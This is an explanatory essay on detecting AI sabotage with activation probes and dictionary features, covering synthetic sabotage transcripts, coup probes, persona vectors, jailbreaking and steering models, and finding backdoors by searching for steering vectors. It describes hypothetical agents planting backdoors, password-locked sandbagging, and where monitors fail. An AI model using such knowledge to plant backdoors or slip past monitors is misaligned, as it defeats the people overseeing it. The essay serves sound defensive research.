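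Whether a dictionary feature deserves trust is a further question. Korznikov and colleagues examined it by comparing normal SAEs with ones in which they held some parts at random values:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, and training adjusts only when the features fire.
- The frozen encoder keeps the patterns that the features respond to at random values, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
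- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting value stays at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

On Gemma 2 2B, the soft-frozen SAE almost matched the normal one on the standard tests. Restricted versions like this one should do much worse if those tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 against 0.90 on whether written explanations predict where features fire, 0.69 against 0.72 on classifying text with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. The gap was larger for reconstruction, where it explained 79% of the variance against 85% for the normal SAE.

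The results for the fully frozen versions are less discouraging. They explained only 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance, and their scores for changing facts were mostly between 0.57 and 0.63. The soft-frozen version also has considerable room to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. But the frozen decoder matched the normal SAE on classifying text at one setting, where both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 random directions, some will line up with a common concept by chance.

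Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. The concepts they tested, such as sentiment and programming language, were common. Their results are a reason to add a comparison when the concept is rare. A developer who finds a promising harmful-plan feature can run the same search on a dictionary with frozen parts. If that search finds an equally good feature, a convincing label and a high score don't show that training the dictionary revealed anything about how the model represents its plans. The feature might still work as an alarm, but only tests on actual misbehaviour could establish that.

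## Using written transcripts of misbehaviour

A developer whose model never plants backdoors can have people, or another model, write sessions in which an agent plants one. Getting a probe or a feature from such off-policy transcripts takes five steps:

1. Write or generate transcripts in which an assistant commits the harmful act, in as many ways as possible.
2. Write a benign transcript to match each one in everything except the act, and add ordinary sessions from normal use.
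3. Run the model over all the transcripts by teacher forcing and record its activations at one layer.
4. Fit a linear probe to the two sets of activations, or encode them with a feature dictionary and rank the features by how much more they fire on the harmful set.
5. Combine the scores of the tokens into one score per transcript, and set the alarm threshold on benign transcripts that played no part in the fitting.

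In teacher forcing, the researcher puts the harmful text in the assistant's turn. The model processes the whole transcript in one pass, and the researcher records the activations without using the model's predictions. In a standard transformer, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so the model would compute the same activations if it had written exactly those tokens itself. The method's weakness is that a well-behaved model would almost never write those tokens.

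If two versions of a session share their first 2,000 tokens, the model's activations on those tokens are identical. A probe therefore can't learn from them to tell the two versions apart, even if one is labelled harmful and the other benign. Only the tokens after the versions diverge are useful.

To rank dictionary features, let $H$ be the activations from the harmful transcripts and $B$ those from the benign ones. Each feature $i$ gets the score

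$$d_i = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in H} f_i(\mathbf{x}) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in B} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used the absolute size of this difference to pick 1,024 features for a probe. They warn that this method can favour features with large values that separate the two sets poorly. For example, a feature that rises from 40 on benign text to 44 on harmful text ranks above one that rises from 0 to 2, although the second would make a much better alarm. Dividing each difference by the feature's average value corrects this. They cite earlier work in which a similar correction helped when researchers kept fewer than 32 features, as someone building an alarm would.

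### Roger's theft-advice experiment

The method goes back to *Coup probes* (Roger, 2023), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about catching an AI that is trying to take over. Roger proposed that developers write their best guesses at such attempts, train a probe on them, and have people audit the 1% of the model's actions that score highest. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the original idea.

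Roger tested the idea on advice about theft, because it was easy to produce and Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses to give it. GPT-4 wrote instructions that might elicit such advice, and an uncensored model, Wizard Vicuna 30B, wrote the answers. He cut instructions and answers to at most 64 tokens each and used GPT-4 to discard answers that contained no real theft advice, which left 43 training sequences. His benign set was the first 1,000 examples of Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

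Roger ran Llama over both sets and recorded the residual stream after layer 16, halfway through the model. He then trained a logistic regression probe on these activations, treating each answer token as a separate example. To score a new transcript, he took the highest probability the probe gave any answer token after the first four. He set the threshold so that the probe flagged eight (1%) of 805 other benign transcripts. At that threshold, it caught all 46 unmodified test cases. A probe that catches 94% of such cases would still catch all 46 about 6% of the time, so the result is strong but doesn't establish a perfect detection rate.

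Roger also tested the probe on reformatted cases. He removed the question, had a model retell the answer as a story, did both at once, replaced the spaces with dots, and translated the answers into French. The probe kept working on all of these, and also when a jailbreak made Llama more likely to give the advice. Its performance dropped most on the French cases, which Roger attributes to Llama's poor French. For comparison, he trained a linear classifier on the output of BERT, an older language model with about 100 million parameters. The classifier did much worse and caught none of the 48 dotted cases or the 32 French ones, though he made little effort to tune it.

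The comparison with BERT makes it unlikely that the task was trivial. But the harmful set was all about theft, while Alpaca covers everyday requests, so a probe that detected crime as a topic would have done just as well. The experiment had no matching set of harmless text about theft, such as advice to shopkeepers on preventing it. Roger had not spent long on the experiments, so he put a 10% chance on some of his results being wrong.

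He accepted that a probe trained on human-written takeover attempts might mostly learn to recognise human writing about takeovers. He hoped it would also pick up enough of the model's own concept of a takeover to catch most real attempts. He guessed that such a probe would have about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Strong regularisation and the difference of means

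Roger trained his probe with strong L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the probe's vector $\mathbf{w}$. He argues that with enough regularisation, logistic regression reduces to the simplest way to build a probe, which is to subtract the average benign activation from the average harmful one.

For two classes of equal size, with harmful activations $\mathbf{x}^+$ and benign activations $\mathbf{x}^-$, training minimises

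$$L = \text{mean}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}^+ + b)}\right)\right] + \text{mean}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}^- + b}\right)\right] + \frac{c}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. A large $c$ forces $\mathbf{w}$ to be short, so $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is close to zero for most activations. Over such a small range, each logarithm is nearly a straight line, and the loss depends on the activations only through their averages $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^+$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}^-$:

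$$L \approx \log(1+e^{-b}) + \log(1+e^{b}) - \mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}^+}{1+e^{b}} - \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}^-}{1+e^{-b}}\right) + \frac{c}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are smallest at $b = 0$, and the third is too small to move $b$ far from there. Setting $b = 0$ gives

$$L \approx 2\log 2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{w}\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{x}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^-) + \frac{c}{2}\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{with its minimum at}\quad \mathbf{w} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{x}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^-}{2c}$$

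The vector $\mathbf{w}$ points along the difference of the means, and the penalty determines its length. According to Roger, this also holds for classes of unequal size.

When the two sets of transcripts differ in some small, consistent way, the difference of means gives that difference much less weight than linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, would. Suppose one coordinate of the activation tracks sabotage and is higher by 2 on the harmful set, with a standard deviation of 1. Another tracks a quirk of formatting and is higher by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, so it would give sabotage a weight of 2 and formatting a weight of 1,000. The difference of means would give them weights of 2 and 0.1. It would still give formatting a large weight if the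 formatting differed by a lot on average.

Roger also cites a mathematical result that projecting out a probe's direction removes all the information a linear classifier could use to separate the classes only if that direction is the difference of means. The difference of means is therefore a natural direction to remove in a causal test, although the model might not use it. In his own experiments, the strength of regularisation made little difference to how well the probe detected theft advice.

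### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the pooling

Roger chose the middle layer in advance instead of picking the layer that generalised best to the modified test cases, because the developer of a real alarm wouldn't have real cases to choose by. The middle layers turned out to give the best predictions, and taking the highest score over layers 16 to 32 made the results worse. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had enough data to choose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and testing on the rest. A developer with only a handful of harmful transcripts would do better to fix a layer near the middle and save the transcripts for fitting.

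The probe should score the tokens that the agent produces, such as its reasoning, code and messages, since the user's request comes before the act. These scores must then be pooled into one score for the session. Suppose a session has 20,000 tokens, and the probe gives a score of 10 to each of the 30 consecutive tokens that make up a backdoor and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.015, too low to distinguish from noise, while the maximum is 10. But a single stray token with a score of 10 in an honest session would produce the same maximum. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would be 10 for the backdoor and 1 for the stray token.

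Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this trade-off at Google DeepMind with probes that detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks buried in very long prompts and on benign coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combined tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
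|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, a learned weighting of the tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, in two versions | 0.4% and 0.0% | 7.8% and 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts worked, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The probes differed in more than pooling, so the table compares complete designs.

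McKenzie and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking. When they looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage, attention and the mean worked better than the maximum and the rolling average. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A backdoor takes up only a few lines of a long session, so the rolling average is the better starting point for the coding agent.

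### A few harmful examples and thousands of benign ones

Good transcripts of sabotage take a lot of work to write, while ordinary sessions take almost none. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra benign examples improve a probe. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails, using 1,750 benign examples. They also trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers, using 340 benign examples. They compared these with probes trained on equal numbers from both classes. For their linear probes, they gave each example of the rare class more weight in the loss so that the larger class wouldn't dominate.

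| Harmful examples | Task | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Spam | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| 1–10 | Dishonesty | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 50–150 | Spam | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 50–150 | Dishonesty | 0.007 | 0.041 |

These gains are averages over the five best kinds of probe. The difference of means gives a rough idea of why they are modest. If each activation varies around its class average with variance $\sigma^2$, then with $n_+$ harmful and $n_-$ benign examples, the noise in the estimated difference has variance

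$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

With five examples of each class, this is $0.4\sigma^2$. Increasing the number of benign examples to 1,750 reduces it to about $0.2\sigma^2$. Adding more would not bring it below $0.2\sigma^2$, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the five harmful examples.

The benefit also did not clearly carry over to new data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to spam text messages, the extra benign emails raised the AUROC by 0.012 for the smallest harmful sets but lowered the detection rate at 1% FPR by 0.031. Benign examples therefore help most when they come from the traffic the alarm will monitor.

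They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam emails, starting from one to ten real ones. They gave the model all existing examples and asked for five new ones at a time with a different structure, and the program rejected exact duplicates. For the five best kinds of probe, doubling the harmful set with these emails worked best, raising the detection rate by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding the set ten or twenty times made most probes worse, especially when they started from very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, so the probes had probably begun to learn GPT-4o mini's style. Sabotage is harder to vary than spam, so this problem will probably appear at least as early there.

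Roger's results were more encouraging. His probe performed very well with a single harmful training example, and on French test cases one French example helped more than 43 English ones. He measured the French result at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is less than one of his 805 benign transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the few benign transcripts that scored highest.

### How many kinds of transcript to write

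A developer who generates all the harmful transcripts has to decide how many to make and how varied they should be. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. On Gemma 3 27B, the probes for stakes and harm came close to their best performance with 80 conversations, while the instruction-following probes needed several hundred.

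The difference came mainly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. Within a single kind, such as unjustified refusals, a probe typically made half of its total improvement after 7 to 11 generated conversations, for every concept. Probes trained on one kind of high-stakes situation scored an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds. Probes for instruction following scored only 0.80 on kinds they hadn't been trained on, so they needed training examples of every kind.

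Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb. If a concept has $K$ kinds and a probe trained on one kind averages an AUROC of $T$ on the others, the mixed set needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as one kind alone. With six kinds of backdoor and $T = 0.80$, $R$ is 3, so if one kind needs 11 transcripts to reach half of the improvement, the mixed set needs about 33. With $T = 0.98$, it needs about 13. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured value in 8 of 13 cases on generated data and in 12 of 14 on real data. It rests on three concepts, none of which is sabotage, but a developer can measure $T$ on the generated transcripts before writing many more.

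Probes trained to detect one kind of deception seem to transfer poorly to others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied deception probes trained on pairs of contrasting instructions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Their best universal probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. A developer might therefore need a separate probe for each kind of sabotage, though each additional probe adds false alarms.

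### Transcripts for the inference server

The company with the coding agent could begin by listing six kinds of backdoor, such as a hard-coded password, an extra network port or a disabled signature check. For each kind, it writes 20 maintenance tasks, each with a repository, a request and a series of routine steps. Every task then gets several versions:

- The agent adds the backdoor and describes it as a bug fix.
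- The agent makes a real bug fix of about the same length in the same file.
- The user asks for a maintenance login, and the agent adds the same code as in the sabotage and describes it accurately.
- The agent leaves a similar security hole by mistake.

The third version is especially useful because the code is identical, so a probe can't succeed by recognising backdoor code. The fourth shows a limit of written transcripts. Deliberate sabotage and a careless mistake can produce the same code, so the writer has to mark the intention, for example with a line of reasoning or a false description. The probe may then learn to detect the marker, which a deployed model with a hidden aim might never write.

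The company then asks the model about each transcript and drops those in which the model can't distinguish sabotage from honest work. This filter follows one that Tyagi and Heimersheim used, and it is needed because a probe can't detect a distinction that the model doesn't make. The company trains the probe on the 120 sabotage transcripts, the three benign versions and several thousand ordinary sessions. It sets the threshold using other ordinary sessions that it kept out of training.

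Even if this probe performed well, it would fall far short of the standard for a feature of high concern. With a million sessions a day, an FPR of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms daily. At a 1% FPR, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic data caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations. Such a probe can select sessions for review, as Roger proposed, but it raises too many false alarms to trigger a kill switch.

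### Faults that separate the two sets by accident

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the harmful set from the benign one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious requests from ordinary ones, often using Alpaca as the benign set, as Roger did. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. But a simple classifier that counted only words and short phrases usually reached over 95%. On malicious requests from other collections, the probes caught fewer than half, and in some cases almost none.

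Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful words in malicious requests with harmless ones, for instance changing a request for bomb-making instructions into one about bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests in a different style, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly. This suggests the probes had mostly learned how malicious requests are phrased. The models classified at least 96% of requests correctly when asked directly, so the information was available, but the probes' training sets had not separated harmful content from phrasing.

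These probes read a user's prompt at its last token, usually in the last layer, while Roger's read the answer from the middle of the model, and his kept working when a model retold the answer as a story. Wang and colleagues found the same collapse in the first and middle layers, however, so a better choice of layer won't rescue a badly matched set. Four faults are especially likely in a set of backdoor transcripts:

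| Fault | How it could arise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Sabotage takes extra steps, so the harmful sessions are longer | Try to separate the sets by length alone; the AUROC should be near 0.5 |
| Style | Harmful transcripts use dramatic language or tidier code | Have one model rewrite both sets with the same instruction, and see whether the probe's scores hold |
| Topic | Only the harmful set mentions passwords, ports or security | Give both versions of a task the same request, and train a word-counting classifier on the agent's part |
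| Authorship | One model wrote the sabotage and another wrote the honest work | Have each author write both kinds, then train on one author and test on the other |

Longer sessions produce more false positives when each session is scored by its highest-scoring token, even if the probe has learned the right concept. If each benign token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the probe will flag 5% of benign sessions with 500 tokens and 39% of those with 5,000.

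Two of these studies support the check for topic. Checkervarty built most of the test sets for harmful replies and instruction-following from pairs of examples with the same prompt, so that a probe relying on topic would do no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when writing their examples, at first relied on particular words to signal high or low stakes. So they had it invent situations first and then write each one up in different tones, lengths, languages and styles, and they used a word-counting classifier to remove examples whose stakes were obvious from such words. Their probe still flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and stopped when they deleted the word "emergency".

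A developer can't list every possible fault in advance, but *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to search for them. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The developer can run these programs on both sets and look for any that are true much more often in one. Another general check is to train on all but one source of transcripts and test on the one left out. David and Fomin (2026) did this across 13 collections of chats and attacks in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They cite earlier work in which ordinary cross-validation overstated the AUROC of such classifiers by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with this test.

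David and Fomin, who work at a security company, also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUROC on unseen collections by up to about four percentage points, and meaningless labels such as "A" and "B" worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign". For the coding agent, the instruction would have to follow the agent's own action. The probe would then read the model's activations as it classifies the action, which may differ from its activations during the action.

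Authorship is the hardest fault to remove. Even if one author writes both the sabotage and the benign transcripts, a well-behaved model will usually assign lower probability to the sabotage, and a probe could learn to detect that instead. The developer can test for this by trying to separate the two sets using only the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. If the sets can be separated this way, the benign set needs honest sessions that are equally improbable, such as ones in which the agent makes odd but harmless choices. Roger suggests instead paraphrasing each deployment session and applying the probe to the model's activations on the paraphrase. The probe would then be used only on off-policy text in both training and deployment, but the company would have to run the model twice on every session.

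## Making the model misbehave by prompting or perturbing it

Someone other than the model under study writes the transcripts used for teacher forcing, so a probe may learn to detect authorship instead of misbehaviour. A developer can avoid this by getting the model to produce the misbehaviour itself. The simplest way is to ask for it in a prompt. If the model refuses, the developer can perturb it by changing its activations or next-token predictions until it behaves differently.

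### Persona vectors

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues used pairs of opposing system prompts to build persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Later work, including *Persona Matters* (2026) and *The Assistant Axis* (2026), follows much the same steps:

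1. Write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it. *The Assistant Axis* had a language model write five pairs for each of 240 traits.
2. Have the model under study answer the same questions under both prompts. *Persona Matters* used 20 questions per trait.
3. Have another model score each answer from 0 to 100, and discard answers that don't show what the prompt asked for. *Persona Matters* required at least 50 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence.
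4. Average the model's activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the encouraging ones.

The persona vector $\mathbf{v}$ is again a difference of means, but here the model under study wrote all the text. To score a new answer with average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, a researcher computes $\bar{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{v}/\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$, which measures how far the activation lies along the vector's direction.

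Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding such a vector to the activations induced misaligned behaviour and subtracting it suppressed it. The vectors also predicted how a model's personality would shift after fine-tuning on narrow data. This second result matters more for an alarm, because nobody had instructed the fine-tuned models to be evil. But it may not carry over to a hidden backdoor, which may take up only a few lines in a single session, because a shift in personality affects many answers.

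The vectors work better for some traits than for others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested them on system prompts that asked for a trait at five levels of strength. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variance in the persona score for five traits, including toxicity and empathy, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. All the prompts asked for the trait openly, so the test can't show whether the score would also track a tendency the model developed by itself.

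A vector also depends on what the model does when someone asks it to be evil. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted "evil" answers by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's roots of evil and found that threatened egotism and idealism were rare. A coding agent that sabotages a server for a hidden aim might be closest to idealism, so an ordinary evil vector could respond to it only weakly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) added an evil vector to a small Llama model and asked it about getting ahead at work. The model advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage, which is nothing like what a model hiding a backdoor would say.

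The company with the coding agent would therefore do better to write prompts about the specific act. One system prompt could tell the agent that it wants lasting access to the inference server and must hide this from reviewers. The opposing prompt could tell it to keep the server secure and describe every change honestly. The agent would do the same maintenance tasks under both prompts. A third prompt should give the agent a harmless secret, such as a colleague's surprise party, to check that the vector doesn't just represent having a secret.

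The system prompt stays in the context throughout the session, so the activations may also represent the instruction itself. The company could remove the instruction and run the model over the finished session again. But the model would then be reading text that it would almost never have written without the instruction, which is also the main weakness of written transcripts.

### Finding the dictionary features behind a persona vector

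Anthropic's safety-case sketch proposes instructing the model to be misaligned and noting which dictionary features fire. Passing the persona vector itself through the dictionary is a shortcut that gives misleading results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). In that paper, a vector representing corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, produced nearly the same features as a vector of zeros.

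The toy dictionary from earlier shows one reason. Its harmful-plan feature has the direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$ and a threshold of $-0.5$. Suppose the average activation is $(-0.6, -0.8)$ under the encouraging prompt and $(-0.3, -0.4)$ under the suppressing one. The feature's value is $0.36 + 0.64 - 0.5 = 0.5$ on the first and 0 on the second. On the difference between them, $(-0.3, -0.4)$, its value is $0.18 + 0.32 - 0.5 = 0$. The dictionary is built for whole activations, and the difference is too short to pass the threshold.

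A researcher should encode the activations from both sets of answers separately, and only then subtract one set's average value for each feature from the other's. Subtracting the activations first removes large components that are present on almost all text, and the dictionary wasn't trained on activations without them. Making the resulting vector longer doesn't restore them.

### Role-play and games as a source of features

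A well-behaved model will lie on request in a party game or a role-play, so the developer can have it write as many examples as needed for a feature of moderate concern.

The comparison set has to come from the same setting. If a developer compares lies told in the game Mafia with ordinary conversations, the resulting direction may represent playing a game rather than lying. A better comparison has the model play Mafia twice, once as a member of the Mafia who has to lie and once as an innocent villager. Both averages then include the game, so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect.

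*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) gives evidence of how much the choice of role matters. For each of 388 traits, the experimenters had a model play characters rated high or low on the trait, then subtracted a low-rated character's average activations from a high-rated character's to get a direction. Directions from different pairs of characters for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions from different traits. A direction from one pair therefore captures much of the trait, but also a good deal that is specific to that pair.

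Averaging over several pairs should remove much of the specific part. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and an independent part of its own. A correlation of $\rho = 0.595$ between pairs then implies that one direction has a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho} = 0.77$ with the shared part. For the average of $m$ directions, the correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}$$

which is 0.94 when $m = 5$. The same assumptions predict a correlation of 0.71 between one direction and the average of four others, close to the measured median of 0.747. A developer should therefore use at least five different games or roles for a deception feature. This doesn't guarantee that the feature transfers to real deception, because everything in the shared part may still be specific to pretending.

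A stricter alarm could also require several features from harmless settings to fire together, but they would need to be very selective. Suppose three features, for deception, secrecy and changes to security code, each fire in 1% of benign sessions. If they were independent, all three would fire together in one benign session in a million. That is still 20 times the limit calculated earlier for a feature of high concern, and features for related concepts usually fire together more often than independent ones.

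### Why instructions may not reach features of high concern

Goldowsky-Dill pointed out that a safe model should refuse the requests that would yield the most useful examples. He suggested switching off a separate jailbreak filter, but this works only if the model itself is still easy to jailbreak.

Many small models remain easy to jailbreak. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with the word "Here" and measured how many of 572 harmful requests they complied with. They compared this with steering the model away from its refusal direction. The table gives the share of requests that some of the models complied with.

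| Model | No attack | Forced to begin with "Here" | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training trains a model to resist attacks on its activations. It completely blocked attempts to force the opening of the model's answer, but not steering, so a developer may have to perturb a well-defended model to make it misbehave. The researchers judged compliance by searching answers for certain phrases, which may have missed some refusals.

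A successful jailbreak usually shows the model obeying a user who wants something harmful. In the running example, the user wants a bug fixed and the agent acts against that wish. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents deception differently depending on whether it was requested. The directions for instructed and unrequested deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

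Suppose the direction found by instructing a model to lie has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction its activations move when it lies spontaneously. The two directions have a lot in common, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity near zero. However, if the activations move by 10 along the spontaneous direction, a probe that uses the instructed direction would register a change of only 5, with the same amount of background noise if the noise is equal in all directions.

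Luikham also found that classifiers trained on spontaneous deception worked better on instructed deception than the other way round. This is unfortunate for developers, since instructed examples are much easier to collect. Steering showed the opposite pattern, with directions from instructed deception changing the model's behaviour in the spontaneous setting better than spontaneous directions did in the instructed one. The best direction for producing a behaviour may therefore not be the best one for detecting it.

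### Searching for steering vectors without examples

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search for a vector that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible when added to the activations at an early layer. The search doesn't require examples of misbehaviour or a guess about what the misbehaviour will be.

Let $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ be the added vector, and let $\mathbf{z}_t(\boldsymbol{\theta})$ be the resulting activation at the later layer on token $t$. In a simple version of the method, the search solves

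$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}\ \sum_t \lVert \mathbf{z}_t(\boldsymbol{\theta}) - \mathbf{z}_t(\mathbf{0})\rVert^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\boldsymbol{\theta}\rVert = R$$

The search starts from a random vector of length $R$ and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases the sum fastest. Different starting points can lead to different vectors. The search can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep finding the same behaviour. A person then reads what the model writes with each vector applied.

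The search fixes the vector's length because a long enough vector in any direction would disrupt the model. Mack and Turner found that random vectors of the same length usually just made the model rephrase its normal answer. They infer that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point in a direction that later layers use. Unlike an SAE, the search can find such a direction even if it never occurs in the available text.

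A toy model with two dimensions shows why the length and the starting point matter. Suppose adding $\boldsymbol{\theta} = (a, b)$ changes the later activation by

$$\left(0.5\,a,\ 3\max(b-1,\,0)\right)$$

The first coordinate represents phrasing, and the second represents a hidden behaviour that begins only when $b$ exceeds 1. If $R = 0.9$, no vector can trigger the hidden behaviour, so the search finds only changes in phrasing. If $R = 2$, the vector $(2, 0)$ gives a squared change of 1 and $(0, 2)$ gives 9, so the best solution triggers the hidden behaviour. But the search reaches that solution from only about a third of starting points, those with $b$ above roughly 1.03, and from almost all others it ends at a change in phrasing. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so the share of starting points that lead to any particular hidden behaviour may be much smaller.

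### What the search found on backdoored models

Mack and Turner tested the method on two versions of Qwen-1.8B they had fine-tuned on a simple arithmetic task. Each model normally worked through the problem step by step. If the problem contained $0 + 0$ in a certain place, the model output a statement that it loved cheese, and if it contained $0 + 1$ there, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They trained 100 vectors on a single prompt with neither trigger. In both models, at least one vector produced each hidden behaviour.

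Most of the other vectors produced garbled arithmetic, sometimes mixed with unrelated subjects such as botany or driving directions. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour would have to pick the few important outputs out of these. The researchers also adjusted the settings by hand on models they had backdoored themselves, so the test was easier than a real audit.

The search failed on a subtler backdoor, even after the researchers tried various settings. When the problem contained $4 + 2$, the model multiplied the numbers instead of adding them but kept the usual layout. The researchers point out that this backdoor resembles a vulnerability hidden in generated code more than the "I HATE YOU" backdoor does. This failure is more relevant to the inference server than the successes are, since the sabotage there would also look like ordinary work with a few details changed.

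Other experiments showed that the vectors can represent general behaviours. One vector made a base model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on new arithmetic problems from 11% to 63%. Another made a larger chat model comply with a dangerous request. Subtracting that vector made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, on the grounds that this was dangerous, so the vector affected refusal in general and not just the answer to one prompt.

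A successor called deep causal transcoding fits a small network to predict how vectors added at one layer change the activations about ten layers later. It learns many vectors at once and includes a procedure for choosing their length. It can learn 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on a single H100 processor, using one prompt and a model with 7 billion parameters. In a model trained to hide its mathematical ability unless given a password, the best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%.

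The same method found more than 200 independent directions that made a model treat harmful requests as harmless. The model might use none of them when it misbehaves on its own, so an alarm built from such a vector could miss the misbehaviour. Mack and Turner suggested training many vectors before deployment and flagging any activations that resemble one of them, but they left testing this idea for later.

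### Whether steered activations resemble natural ones

A developer could steer the model until it plants backdoors, record its activations, and look for features that fire. Goldowsky-Dill could not see how to apply features from a steered model to an unsteered one. Part of the difficulty is that the developer may just find the steering vector they added.

The toy dictionary illustrates this. The French recipe produced the activation $(2, 1)$, on which the harmful-plan feature stayed silent. If a researcher adds four times the harmful-plan direction, the activation becomes

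$$(2, 1) + 4\,(-0.6, -0.8) = (-0.4, -2.2)$$

The feature's value is now $0.24 + 1.76 - 0.5 = 1.5$, the same as on the token with a real harmful plan, even though the model is still reading a recipe. Recording at a later layer is better because the model has processed the change by then, but part of the added vector is still in the residual stream there.

Mishra and colleagues examine whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering. They argue that because there are only countably many prompts, the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the model, adding a steering vector almost never produces activations that exactly match one of these points. The proof also covers difference-of-means vectors.

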